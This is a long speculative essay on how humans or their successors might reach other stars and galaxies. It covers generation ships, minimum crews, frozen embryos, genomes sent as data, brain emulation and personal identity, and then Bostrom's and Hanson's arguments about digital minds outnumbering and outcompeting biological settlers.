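A ship carrying living people would weigh at least thousands of tonnes, and its other problems would get worse with distance. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light years away, and *HERITAGE* (Marin, 2017) puts the trip at 423 years for a ship travelling at 1% of light speed. Andromeda is about 600,000 times as far away, and even at 99% of light speed the trip would take about 360,000 years by the ship's own clocks.

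People who study interstellar travel have suggested five ways to get humans to a distant destination. A ship could carry a living crew whose descendants would arrive, adults in suspended animation, frozen embryos, genetic data from which machines would grow new people, or brain emulations. From first to last, these options depend less on keeping a body alive in transit and leave more of the work to machines.

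### Generation ships

A generation ship carries a whole community, whose distant descendants reach the destination. *World ships* (Hein, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reviews the largest kind, defined as a self-sufficient ship that carries more than 100,000 people at less than 10% of the speed of light.

| Design | People | Dry mass (tonnes) | Propellant (tonnes) | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzmann starship | 20,000, growing to 200,000 | 300,000 | 3 million | 0.9% of light |
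| Stacked torus | 100,000 | 10 million | 50 million | 1% |
| Dry World (lighter version) | 250,000 | 200 billion | 820 billion | 0.5% |
| Wet World | 250,000 | 2.2 trillion | 9 trillion | 0.5% |

The masses differ so much because the designers assumed different standards of living. The Enzmann ship is as crowded as a dense city and has 15 tonnes of structure for each person who boards. The torus ship, a stack of ring-shaped habitats, is more like a suburb and has 100 tonnes per person. The Wet World, a cylinder with a sea inside, has nearly 9 million tonnes per person. More than 90% of the torus ship's mass is radiation shielding. Its designers later suggested using the deuterium carried for braking as the shield, since the engines would not burn it until the last years of the voyage.

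All these ships need fusion engines, which nobody has built, and a sealed ecosystem that lasts for centuries. The crew would have to farm, because vitamins in dried food break down. Hein and colleagues cite a calculation by Marin's team that 500 people on a mixed diet would need 0.45 square kilometres of farmland, or 900 square metres each. Supporting one person in an industrial country on Earth takes 3 to 10 hectares, or 30 to 110 times as much, according to Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025). Some of that difference is waste that a ship could avoid, but some is forest and soil that clean the air and water, and onboard machinery would have to do that instead. Sealed ecosystems have a poor record so far. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a giant glasshouse in Arizona, for two years, and its managers had to pump in oxygen after the level fell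 from 21% to about 14%.

Repairs may be harder still. Hein and colleagues report that a world ship would need three replacement parts every second to reach a reliability of 99.99%, or one every 20 seconds for 85%. At the higher rate, the ship would use 40 billion parts on the way to Proxima. No crew could find and fix faults that fast, so Hein and colleagues conclude that the ship would need an automated system run by an advanced AI. People on a generation ship could still build the settlement and live in it, but they would depend on machines to keep the ship running.

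The price would be around 10^16 dollars, roughly 90 times what the world economy now produces in a year. Hein and colleagues expect the economy to be able to pay for it sometime between 2300 and 3000, and they think other ways of sending people may well be ready by then.

### How many people must board

Estimates of the smallest workable crew differ by a factor of 400. The anthropologist John Moore, who had modelled mating in small bands of hunter-gatherers, proposed 150 to 180 people for a voyage of 200 years. Cameron Smith, in *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014), thought this far too few. He put the minimum at roughly 14,000 for a voyage of about 150 years, or five generations, and recommended 40,000, including 23,400 of reproductive age. He wanted enough genetic variety to withstand inbreeding, the chance loss of genes and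 at least one severe catastrophe.

Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, put the minimum at only 98 people, for a far longer voyage. They assumed a speed of 200 kilometres per second, about the top speed of NASA's Parker Solar Probe. At that speed, the trip to Proxima takes 6,300 years. Their program simulates the pregnancies, accidents and deaths of everyone on board, year by year, on a ship with room for 500. It runs the voyage 100 times, and in year 2500 of each run a disaster strikes 30% of the crew.

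In the simulations, the rules about children mattered more than the size of the crew. When each woman could have about two children, and only between the ages of 35 and 40, a crew of 150 died out after about a tenth of the voyage. A crew of 14,000 under the same rules died out after about 1,300 years, because two children per woman are too few to make up for infertility and early deaths. Crews survived when women could have three children on average while the ship held fewer than 450 people, and couples had to stop conceiving when it held more. The permitted age range also had to start at 33 or earlier. If the rules forbade all inbreeding, a crew of 25 couples (50 people) failed in about half the runs, and a crew of 98 people succeeded in all of them.

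Marin and Beluffi's simulation succeeded in all 100 runs, but that is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The program also leaves out mutation, natural selection and genetic drift, so they treat 98 people as a lower limit. It assumes, too, that about 175 generations comply with population controls. Much of the gap between their estimate and Smith's arises because they looked for the fewest people who could complete the journey, while Smith looked for a number that would arrive in good health. Hein and colleagues propose modules of about 1,000 people, several to a ship, so that a plague or fire in one would not necessarily destroy the others. They point out that early farming villages of about this size lasted for millennia, though, unlike a ship's crew, villagers could marry people from neighbouring settlements.

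At 15 to 100 tonnes of ship per person, Marin and Beluffi's crew would need a ship of 1,500 to 10,000 tonnes, and Smith's would need one of 600,000 to 4 million tonnes. Either ship looks possible for a rich civilisation that wants to reach Proxima and can solve life support.

The trip to Andromeda would take 360,000 years of ship time, which is longer than our species has existed, and after 10,000 generations natural selection might have changed the crew a good deal. Small losses would also become fatal. A ship that leaked one part in 100,000 of its air each year would still have 99.6% of it on reaching Proxima, but less than 3% on reaching Andromeda, with nowhere on the way to get more.

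### Why time dilation helps so little

Clocks on a moving ship run slow by the factor γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), which stays close to 1 until the ship is very near the speed of light. A crew travelling to Proxima at 1% of light speed would age only eight days less than the 423 years the trip takes. The table shows the effect on a trip to Andromeda. Its last column applies the rocket equation from the previous section to Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter engine, the best they considered.

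| Speed | Time on Earth (years) | Time on board (years) | Launch mass per kilogram delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light | 25 million | 24.9 million | 1.2 kilograms |
| 50% | 5 million | 4.3 million | 2.6 kilograms |
| 80% | 3.1 million | 1.9 million | 7 kilograms |
| 99% | 2.5 million | 360,000 | 107 kilograms |
| 99.99999992% | 2.5 million | 100 | about 200,000 tonnes |

To arrive within a century of its own time, a crew would need a γ of 25,000. Ord notes that launch energy and the energy of dust impacts both rise in proportion to γ, and that braking becomes much harder. At the Enzmann ship's 15 tonnes per person, sending one passenger on this schedule would take about half a year of the Sun's output, over 4,000 times the kinetic energy of Armstrong and Sandberg's whole fusion fleet. A dust grain that hits with the energy of a grenade at 99% of light speed would hit with the energy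 of three-quarters of a tonne of TNT at this γ.

Launch methods that use less fuel are slower, so they offer even less time dilation. Gould (2022), in *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"*, proposes swinging a ship past a small black hole that orbits the giant one at the centre of the Milky Way. The ship would leave at about 10% of light speed and could brake with a similar manoeuvre in Andromeda, so it would need hardly any fuel. Its speed depends on how close to the small black hole it can pass before the difference in gravity between its near and far sides tears the hull apart. For a steel box ten metres across, Gould puts the limit at around 100 gravitational radii (750 kilometres for a black hole of five solar masses), which gives a top speed of about 14% of light speed.

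At that distance, the black hole would pull a passenger's head and feet apart with over 300 times the force of Earth's gravity. Living passengers could pass five times farther out, where the pull would be below 3 g, and still leave at about 6% of light speed. A steel ship a kilometre long would have to stay even farther away and would reach only about 3%. These forces therefore don't rule out a crew, but the slower speeds would lengthen the trip from 25 million years to 40 or 80 million, and time dilation would barely shorten it for those on board. Gould says that settling Andromeda depends on learning to reconstruct "humans, transhumans, or androids from digital data".

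Ord's view that such journeys would be particularly hard for flesh-and-blood humans is widely shared. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calls sending human bodies between galaxies "enormously expensive and impractical". Both make the point briefly in papers about cosmology, without an engineering study. "Impractical" seems better supported than "enormously expensive". For a civilisation with a Dyson swarm, launching one 10,000-tonne ship to Andromeda at 99% of light speed would take only a few seconds of the Sun's output, but nobody knows how to keep its passengers alive for 360,000 years.

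### Suspended animation

Sleeping adults would need no farms or schools on the way, and once awake they could build the settlement themselves. While they slept, machines would have to fly and repair the ship and watch over them, and then revive them.

Hibernation slows the body's chemistry, whereas cryopreservation stops it. Hibernation might be enough for a short trip. If it slowed ageing tenfold, a passenger would be 42 years older on reaching Proxima, but 36,000 years older on reaching Andromeda, so the longer trip would require stopping ageing completely. As of 2020, according to Hein and colleagues, the longest biostasis anyone had achieved was under an hour, and crews in hibernation would probably need to wake at intervals. In 2023 a team at the University of Minnesota had more success with single organs, transplanting rat kidneys that worked after up to 100 days in a frozen, glass-like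 state. But a kidney is much simpler than a brain, and no one has revived a whole mammal from that state.

Crowl, Hunt and Hein (2012), in *Embryo Space Colonisation to Overcome the Interstellar Time Distance Bottleneck*, add that cosmic rays could limit how long frozen people can travel. A living body repairs much of its radiation damage as it occurs, but a frozen body accumulates damage until it is thawed. The Earth's atmosphere shields us about as well as ten metres of water would, and at sea level it still lets through around 0.3 millisieverts of cosmic radiation a year. Behind an equally good shield, a frozen passenger would receive about 0.13 sieverts on the way to Proxima, which is tolerable. On the way to Andromeda, the passenger would receive about 100 sieverts, and 5 sieverts in a short time is usually fatal. These figures are rough, since cosmic rays may be scarcer between galaxies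 and a ship could carry a thicker shield, but they suggest that very long journeys would still harm frozen passengers.

### Frozen embryos

Crowl, Hunt and Hein propose sending frozen embryos. Many starship designs are fast, and therefore difficult, because their designers want results within a scientist's career. If the aim is to ensure that humanity survives somewhere, a ship can travel slowly, and they suggest that near-future solar sails could launch it.

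Embryos also remove the problem of crew size. A human embryo is 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres across when clinics freeze it, so Smith's 40,000 founders would together weigh less than a gram without their containers. Shielding them would also take less mass. A ball of water ten metres in radius weighs about 4,200 tonnes, while the torus ship's shielding weighs some 9 million tonnes. But a frozen embryo accumulates radiation just as a frozen adult does, so on a journey to Andromeda it would need far better protection than this.

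Freezing is the best-tested part of the plan. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, reported on a Canadian study of 200 children born from frozen eggs, in which birth defects were about as common as in natural pregnancies. *Android Noahs and embryo Arks* (Edwards, 2021) cites a report of a baby born from an embryo stored for 24 years, though the trip to Proxima would take about 18 times as long.

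On arrival, a machine would have to thaw the embryos and bring them to term in artificial wombs. Edwards wrote in 2021 that no system could yet do this from start to finish. Laboratories can grow human embryos for about the first two weeks, and researchers have kept very premature lambs alive outside the mother, which covers the last part of a pregnancy, but nobody has covered the months in between. Hein and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic in ranking the embryo ship, which they call a seed ship, as the most technically mature of their five options.

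Somebody would then have to bring up the children. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *Starship "Egg"*, the first generation grows up with computers, videos and robot nannies, but no human relatives. Edwards gives the job to androids. Hein and colleagues rank the seed ship last for passing on knowledge, because it would have no adults on board to teach the children.

Children need much more than instruction. In late twentieth-century Romanian orphanages, many children had food and shelter but little individual attention, and researchers who followed them found lasting harm to their language, intelligence and ability to form attachments. Children who moved to foster families early did better. A machine parent would therefore have to hold a child's attention and affection for years, notice when something was wrong and know what to do about it. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar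 Exploration and Colonization* (2016) describes a version of the plan that relies on artificial general intelligence, which it defines as an artificial mind more intelligent than today's humans.

The machine would need to raise only one group of children. It could start with a few dozen and keep the other embryos frozen until the first group had grown up and could raise the next. But the method would be awkward to test, because the only real test is to have machines bring up children on Earth, without other people, and see how they turn out.

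An embryo ship therefore uses machines as both carrier and builder, and as parents for about twenty years, but the inhabitants are human.

### Bodies rebuilt from genetic data

A ship could also carry only the information in the embryos instead of the embryos themselves. A person's genome has about 6 billion letters, counting both sets of chromosomes, and fits into 1.5 gigabytes. Genomes for all of Smith's 40,000 founders would take up 60 terabytes. Olson puts the density of present DNA storage at hundreds of petabytes per gram, so storing all the founders' genomes would take less than a milligram of DNA. He concludes that sending the information needed to rebuild human bodies or minds "should not be a limiting factor".

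Data also survive a long voyage better than tissue does, because a probe can repair a damaged file from spare copies, while an embryo cannot repair a broken chromosome while it is frozen.

But the machines at the destination would also have to assemble human chromosomes from simple chemicals and put them into a working egg cell before they could turn to the wombs and the child-rearing. In 2010 Craig Venter's institute made a complete bacterial genome of about a million letters and used it to replace the genome of a living bacterium. A single set of human chromosomes is about 3,000 times as long, and a probe that carried only data would have to make the living cell too. It would also have to supply bacteria, because people depend on the microbes in and around them. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) suggests that a sufficiently capable probe could engineer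 a microbial community to suit local conditions.

Such a machine would produce only newborns. Rebuilding a particular adult, with memories, would require a map of that person's brain and a way to grow a new brain with the same connections, and no known technique comes close to this.

### Brain emulations

Running a brain's map on a computer avoids the problem of regrowing the brain. An emulated traveller needs a computer, a power supply and some means of building, but no wombs or farms. The emulation could do the building itself with a robot body. The ship can store the emulation as data and start it on arrival, so the passenger experiences no delay, whether the trip takes 423 years or 5 million.

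Of all the options, brain emulation depends most on science that does not exist yet. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. In their terms, a simulation reproduces a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of detail. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, the model would probably make up an answer, while an emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none.

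The largest brain fully mapped down to individual connections is an adult fruit fly's, with about 140,000 neurons. By 2025, researchers had imaged several whole brains of larval zebrafish, which have a similar number of neurons, and software had traced the cells, but people were still checking the tracing. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the roundworm *C. elegans*, the first animal mapped, to about $100 for the zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The actual cost today would be higher because mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled and take longer to check.

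A map of a brain's connections does not show how strongly each one acts or how each cell responds. Researchers have to learn that from recordings of a living brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. They expect the problem to persist, since mapping large brains is becoming feasible faster than recording from them.

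Existing models reflect these gaps, and none comes close to emulating a person. Roundworm models with simulated bodies reproduce some specific behaviours, and whole-brain models of the fly reproduce the activity of circuits that biologists already understood. Some simulations on large computer clusters approach the size of a human brain, but they use simplified neurons and don't copy any particular person's brain. Most models leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave, and nobody knows which of these details a faithful emulation would need. These limits don't show that emulation is impossible, and a civilisation that can spend a million years travelling to another galaxy could presumably wait a few centuries for the technology to be developed.

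Emulations might not need a ship of their own. Once a probe has built a receiver, they could transmit themselves to it at the speed of light. Hein and colleagues rank this best or joint best of their five options on every criterion except maturity, where it ties for last. Cosmic expansion limits how far people can travel this way if they first wait to hear that the receiver works. In Olson's model, a settlement can report home and still receive a reply only within a distance of vR/(1 + 2v), where v is the probe's speed as a fraction of light speed and R is the radius of the affectable universe. If the probes travel at half the speed of light, people who wait can reach only an eighth of the volume that the probes can. Those who transmit without waiting could follow the probes almost everywhere, provided that a readable signal can cross such distances.

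### Whether the copy is the traveller

Suppose a perfect emulation of a traveller wakes up near Andromeda with all the traveller's memories. If a person is a pattern, as Moravec holds, the traveller has arrived. On views that tie a person to one continuous body or brain, the emulation is somebody else with the same memories, and the traveller died in the scanner, since the present method of mapping a brain's connections requires slicing up a dead brain.

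The hardest case for the pattern view is duplication. Two probes could carry the same file to different galaxies. Both passengers would remember boarding, but they would then be two people, and one person cannot be identical to both. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters in survival, and that having a future person who is psychologically continuous with you is about as good as ordinary survival, even if there are two such people. Someone who accepts this could regard transmission as travel. Others might still be glad to send a copy, much as people are glad to have descendants, but would not expect to arrive themselves.

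No experiment could show whether a person survives emulation, because the copy would report having survived in either case. Whether emulation counts as a way for existing people to go therefore depends on what the traveller believes about survival. Embryos and genetic data do not raise this problem, because nobody claims that the people who planned the voyage will be there at the end.

### Machine carriers and human inhabitants

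Living people might be able to travel a few light years, at great expense and with machines to do the repairs. Travel between galaxies looks out of reach for them with any current design. A crew would need a closed habitat that runs for hundreds of thousands of years, and frozen bodies or embryos would need extraordinary protection from radiation. These difficulties don't prove that the journey is impossible, and better shielding or biological engineering could reduce them. Still, on present knowledge, it is reasonable to expect that machines, rather than humans, will cross to Andromeda and start building there.

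Even if the probes are machines, the inhabitants could be human. Hein and Baxter describe a class of probe, the "Founder", that would use local materials to prepare a habitat for humans, possibly as part of an embryo programme. Edwards thinks embryos and androids could eventually take humans to distant parts of the galaxy and perhaps beyond. If the probe carries genomes as data, biological settlement adds less than a milligram to the payload, so it doesn't need a slower or heavier ship. Digital settlers then gain no advantage from the cube rule, under which a slower craft reaches far fewer galaxies, because humans could live in every galaxy the probes reach.

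Humans would have to wait for somewhere to live. Hein and colleagues estimate that building space colonies in another star system would take decades and that making a suitable planet habitable would take centuries. Even with a delay that long, humans could still reach almost all the galaxies they could have reached without it.

The plan requires very capable machines. Hein and Baxter argue that a probe limited to what it learned before launch would be almost useless in surroundings very unlike those it trained on, so a Founder would need to learn and design for itself. A machine that can do this, and can also raise children well, has most of the abilities of a digital successor, whether or not it ever takes over from people. Humans would live in Andromeda only if the Founder still wanted to make them after millions of years alone, and then let them run their own affairs. Nobody at home could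 correct it in time, since a report from Andromeda and the reply would together take 5 million years.

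## Why settled regions might fill with digital minds

Suppose a probe reaches another galaxy and builds a swarm around its first star, with human genomes and brain emulations still intact in its memory. It could raise people, run the emulations, do both, or just guard the place. The journey favors neither people nor emulations, because the data for either weigh next to nothing, but two later pressures might favor digital minds. A star may be able to support far more of them than living people, which matters to anyone who wants as much life or thought as possible from a given supply of energy. Digital minds can also multiply as fast as someone can build computers, so they might crowd out slower-growing rivals even where energy is plentiful.

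### Bostrom's two estimates

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimated that settlers from Earth could create about 10^35 biological lives, or about 10^58 lives if computers ran them. *How big is the cosmic endowment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces his reasoning. Both estimates start from the number of stars that probes could reach, which he puts at 6 × 10^18 for probes travelling at half the speed of light and 2 × 10^20 for probes at 99% of it. He gets these figures by multiplying Armstrong and Sandberg's counts of reachable galaxies by about 50 billion stars per galaxy. The rest of the calculation, in round powers of ten, is as follows.

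| Assumption | Biological people | Emulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars reached | 10^20 | 10^20 |
| Share of stars used | 10% | 100% |
| People alive at once around each star used | 10^9 | 10^29 |
| How long this lasts | 10^9 years | 10^18 seconds (about 3 × 10^10 years) |
| Length of one life | 100 years | 100 subjective years |
| Total lives | 10^35 | 10^58 |

The biological column is based on the assumption that one star in ten has a planet people could live on, perhaps after engineering, and that each planet holds a billion people. In the emulated column, a swarm collects all the light of a Sun-like star and powers 10^47 computer operations per second. An emulation needs 10^18 operations per second, so each star supports 10^29 minds. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives a total of 10^85 operations for all the stars. A subjective century takes about 10^27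 operations, so this is enough for 10^58 lives of that length.

The total for digital minds is 10^23 times the total for biological humans. The total number of stars multiplies both figures, so it doesn't affect this ratio. Using every star instead of one in ten accounts for a factor of 10, and the longer duration, with some rounding, accounts for about 100. The other factor of 10^20 comes from having 10^29 emulations around a single star instead of a billion people.

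That difference has two sources of roughly equal size. A swarm collects about 2 billion times as much sunlight as falls on the Earth, and the emulations use far less power each. Sunlight on an Earth-sized planet, shared among a billion people, comes to 170 megawatts per person, while 10^29 emulations sharing the Sun's whole output would have about 4 milliwatts each.

The first source of the digital advantage is living in space habitats, which biological people could do too. Bostrom points out that housing people in O'Neill cylinders, which are large rotating habitats, would raise the biological total to perhaps 10^43. That would reduce the digital advantage to a factor of 10^15, the same ratio as in his "Astronomical Waste" estimates. Even the 10^43 estimate assumes generous resources per person. Marin's team allowed each member of a ship's crew 900 square metres of farmland, which would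 receive about 180 kilowatts in ordinary sunlight on Earth. At that rate the Sun could feed 2 × 10^21 people, and emulations using 4 milliwatts each would outnumber them by about 50 million to one. Builders would run short of material before sunlight, because at 15 tonnes of habitat per person they would need about five times the mass of the Earth.

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, warns against treating Bostrom's 10^23 as a scaling law. He notes that a billion people per star is below almost every estimate of what the Earth alone can support. He instead allows each digital person 20 watts, the power of a human brain, and gives digital people 1% of the Sun's output. The solar system could then hold about 10^23 digital people or 2 × 10^19 biological ones, a ratio of about 10^4. For the Milky Way he gives 10^34 digital people or 10^25 biological ones, which raises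 the ratio to 10^9. This seems to be an arithmetical error, because multiplying 2 × 10^19 by the galaxy's 10^11 stars gives 2 × 10^30 biological people, so the ratio should stay near 10^4. If digital and biological people were given equal shares of power, the ratio would be about a million.

### How much computing a mind needs

The least certain number in the table is the 10^18 operations per second needed to run an emulation. Bostrom's earlier essay *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* cites estimates from 10^14, scaled up from a piece of the retina, to 10^17, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire. Either figure would raise the number of digital lives. But *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom, lists much higher requirements if an emulation must reproduce finer detail. Modelling the electrical behaviour of each part of every neuron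 would take about 10^22 operations per second, and tracking single molecules would take about 10^43. At 10^43, a swarm could run only 10,000 minds, fewer than the number of living people on a single planet.

Few researchers expect that an emulation would have to simulate single molecules, since brains work despite constant molecular noise. But nobody has yet emulated even a worm well enough to measure how much detail is needed, and the digital column depends on that. The requirement also applies only to copies of human brains. Newberry suggests that engineers could redesign digital people to waste less energy, and a designed AI might never have a brain's inefficiencies.

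### The cost of erasing a bit

Bostrom's 10^47 operations per second comes from a physical limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer identified in 1961. A memory cell that could hold either a 0 or a 1 has two possible states. Resetting it to 0 leaves only one, and because total entropy cannot fall, the lost possibilities have to reappear somewhere else, usually as heat. The minimum energy for erasing one bit is

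E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings that take up the heat. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The Sun's 3.8 × 10^26 watts would therefore pay for 1.3 × 10^47 erasures per second, so Bostrom is in effect charging each operation for one erased bit.

Current hardware is far from this limit. A leading AI chip uses roughly a hundred million times as much energy per arithmetic operation, so an emulation running at 10^18 operations per second would draw about half a megawatt, which is more than the sunlight on one person's farmland. The claim that digital people would need little energy to run therefore applies only to future computers.

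The limit applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any calculation in steps that can be reversed. These steps discard no information, so they have no minimum energy requirement. A long-lived machine would still have to erase the errors that noise introduces. Bostrom leaves reversible computing out of his total but mentions that it could add further orders of magnitude.

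### Waiting for a colder universe

Landauer's formula also suggests that a civilisation could do more computation with the same energy if it waited, because the universe is cooling. Its background radiation is now at 2.7 kelvin, and the temperature halves each time space doubles in scale. Cooling the computer alone does not help, because a refrigerator needs energy to pump heat into warmer surroundings. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković argued in *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie* (2017) that a civilisation which wants to compute as much as possible should store its energy and sleep until the background is as cold as it will ever be. They called this aestivation, the word for an animal's summer sleep.

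The cosmic horizon gives off faint radiation at around 3 × 10^-30 kelvin, so the background cannot get colder than that. The background will take about 100 doublings of space, or 1.2 trillion years, to cool that far. The same store of energy could then power about 10^30 times as many erasures as at today's background temperature.

Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in a 2019 comment in *Foundations of Physics* that a computer can put its unwanted entropy into any system that is not yet as disordered as it could be, not only into the cosmic background. The simplest example is a spare memory full of zeros. A computer can swap each unwanted bit for a zero, so a million zeros will absorb a million errors at any temperature. The present universe is full of matter in comparably orderly states, and each bit of remaining order can cancel one bit of error now or later. A civilisation would therefore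 gain from waiting only if the background were its only outlet for entropy, which might be true in the very distant future but isn't today.

The rebuttal looks right to me about the 10^30 gain, or at least the burden of proof now lies with those who defend waiting, since Bennett and his colleagues modelled the effect explicitly and the original paper did not. If waiting had worked, it would have favoured digital minds overwhelmingly, because a human body has to stay at about 310 kelvin however cold space becomes. Settled regions would also have stayed dormant for over a trillion years. Without that gain, settlers have no thermodynamic reason to delay, and the comparison is again between milliwatts or watts for a digital mind and kilowatts for a human.

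### Room for both

Energy efficiency is a reason to fill a settlement with digital minds only if somebody there wants the greatest number of minds or the most computation, so these ratios don't show that biological people would have to be replaced. Even then, a small biological population would use very little of the available energy. An Earth-like planet receives about one part in 2 billion of its star's light. If one star in ten had a planet with a billion people, as Bostrom assumes in estimating 10^35 biological lives, supporting them all would reduce the digital total by about one part in 20 billion.

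Whether the larger number ought to count for more is an ethical question. There are enough resources to reach almost all of both totals, and the biological share would fall to zero only because of competition or an unusually strict maximiser.

### Hanson's race at the frontier

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, modeled such competition in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He describes space as nearly empty, with scattered "oases" such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis and grows a colony, which later launches more seeds. He assumes that colonies have different preferences, or can develop them, and that nobody can stop a colony from acting on its preferences. He also assumes that an empty oasis goes to whoever lands first.

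A colony that grows for a time s has resources R(s), which increase with s. If each seed costs C, it can launch N = R(s)/C of them. Only one in A survives a flight of distance x, so the number of new colonies per old colony is

G = R(s) / (C × A)

Each generation takes a time T = s + x/v, where v is the speed of the seeds, so the frontier advances at x/T. Suppose that colonies at the frontier launch 1,000 seeds each and 100 survive. A colony that launched only ten seeds, but did so earlier, could still expect one survivor, and its descendants would gradually pull ahead. Others could then overtake them by launching even earlier, until each colony at the leading edge launches just enough seeds to replace itself. The frontier then moves at the greatest speed compatible with G = 1.

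In the model, seeds that are hard to destroy have a large advantage. If the risk per light year is constant, A grows exponentially with distance, and doubling a seed's penetrating power reduces A to its square root. A trillion ordinary seeds are then as effective as a million seeds that penetrate twice as well, or a thousand that penetrate four times as well.

These equations show how much delay slows settlement, though nothing in them refers to digital minds. Suppose colonies hop five light years at half the speed of light, and need 30 years to build a swarm and relaunch. The frontier then moves at about an eighth of light speed. If each colony first spent 200 years preparing a habitat and raising people, it would move at about a fiftieth. Over short distances, settlers who insisted on raising humans before sending the next seed would lose every race to those who launched first, but they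 could avoid the delay by raising humans after launch. On hops of millions of light years, a delay of two centuries hardly matters.

Conditions behind the frontier are less grim than the paper's title suggests. Hanson expects few colonists to stay there, and those who do to be in a hurry to catch up. The wave could therefore leave large regions with plenty of unused resources. Selection for speed explains who reaches a star first, but the frontier soon moves on, and most of the settled volume will always lie behind it.

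### Whether fan-out prevents the race

Armstrong and Sandberg replied that Hanson's process needs many generations, whereas their direct launches would put at most two steps of colonisation between the original culture and any colony. With so few steps, they find it easier to believe that one civilisation could keep the same aims everywhere. They describe Hanson's model as one of short jumps, although his seeds fly much farther than the distance between neighbouring oases. This error doesn't affect their reply, which depends only on the many generations his colonies go through.

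The reply works for a civilisation with no rivals, but it is weaker in a race. A probe that coasts the whole way loses speed as space expands, so one that stops to refuel can beat it. If a stop takes 10,000 years, a traveller at half the speed of light does best to stop about every 10 million light years. After about 40 million years, it overtakes a probe that left at the same time on the direct route. The traveller will have stopped about 400 times by 4 billion light years, the farthest the direct probe can go. Even if each stop took a million years, the best schedule would include about 40 stops over that distance. Faster craft lose less speed by coasting, so they have less reason to stop.

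A competitor who wanted to arrive first would therefore bring back the long chain of generations. *Space races*, a later paper that builds on the same long-range design, concedes that the plan is not optimised for speed and that internal competition might lead to other strategies. Many stops alone would not be enough to start evolution, because selection also needs differences that pass from parent to copy, and a refuelling station that relaunches the same probe introduces no such differences. How reliably probes could keep their aims through so many copies is both an engineering and an economic question.

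Fan-out also does not reduce competition before launch. If a hundred groups in one solar system could each send probes to every galaxy, the first group to do so might hold most of the reachable universe after a single generation. The settlers would still be drawn from the groups most eager to expand, even though no colony had evolved.

In one respect, fast expansion takes little enough energy to reduce competitive pressure. Armstrong and Sandberg's slowest launch uses six hours of a swarm's output, and a Sun-like star shines for billions of years. Using more energy soon adds little speed, because nothing can exceed the speed of light. Going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes three and a half times the launch energy, before counting the extra fuel for braking, and makes the probe less than 1% faster. A settlement could compete at the frontier and still have almost all its energy left for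 whatever kind of life it preferred.

### Copies at work

Competition inside a settlement could last much longer than the race to reach it. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is about an economy on Earth in which brain emulations, or "ems", do nearly all the work, but its main mechanism would apply around any star. Training a human worker takes about twenty years, whereas a trained em can be copied wherever there is a computer and enough power to run it. As long as an em earns more than its hardware and energy cost, somebody profits from making another copy, and the extra workers bring wages down. The copying stops when wages barely cover those costs.

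Employers would copy the best workers most often. Hanson expects most ems (emulated human brains) to descend from perhaps a thousand people or fewer, to run around a thousand times as fast as a human brain, and to spend most of their time working. He thinks the economy might double every month or so. He also thinks ems would remain recognisably human, because engineers could emulate a brain without understanding it and would find it hard to redesign something they had only copied.

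Biological settlers could hardly multiply as fast as digital minds. A settlement that a machine started with 40 children would need nearly 600 years to reach a billion people, even at 3% growth a year, which is fast for any country. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm takes 31 years to build, and its owners could fill the computers in each part with copies as soon as that part was finished. Without some rule to protect their share of the system's energy, the first human generation would reach adulthood with digital minds already using all of it.

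Bostrom took the argument further in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), which warns that evolution may not go on producing creatures with humour, love, play and art. He argues that these traits may have spread because they helped our ancestors to compete, for example by advertising their health or intelligence to possible mates. In a different economy, the same traits might be a waste of time. In one of his scenarios, a population of uploads works constantly and enjoys nothing. In another, uploads gradually hand over parts of their thinking to standard modules that do it better, until the system is very productive but nobody in it is conscious.

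The second scenario requires minds that can be divided into parts with standard connections, and Hanson doubts that emulations can be divided this way in the near term. His doubt is less reassuring over millions of years, with designed AIs also competing. Curiosity, friendship or rest might also make a mind more productive. Bostrom claims only that nothing guarantees this, which I find hard to dispute.

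Fan-out helps little here, because Armstrong and Sandberg's reply addresses selection among settlements but not within them. A distant colony may be only two steps from Earth, but millions of generations of copies could then compete inside it while its star shines.

### Reserving a place

Hanson and Bostrom both say the outcome depends on coordination. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson writes that the mix of greedy and restrained settlers depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Biologists can predict what creatures will be like from the limits they face because creatures hardly coordinate beyond the body or the tribe. A civilisation that could govern its members everywhere would not be predictable this way.

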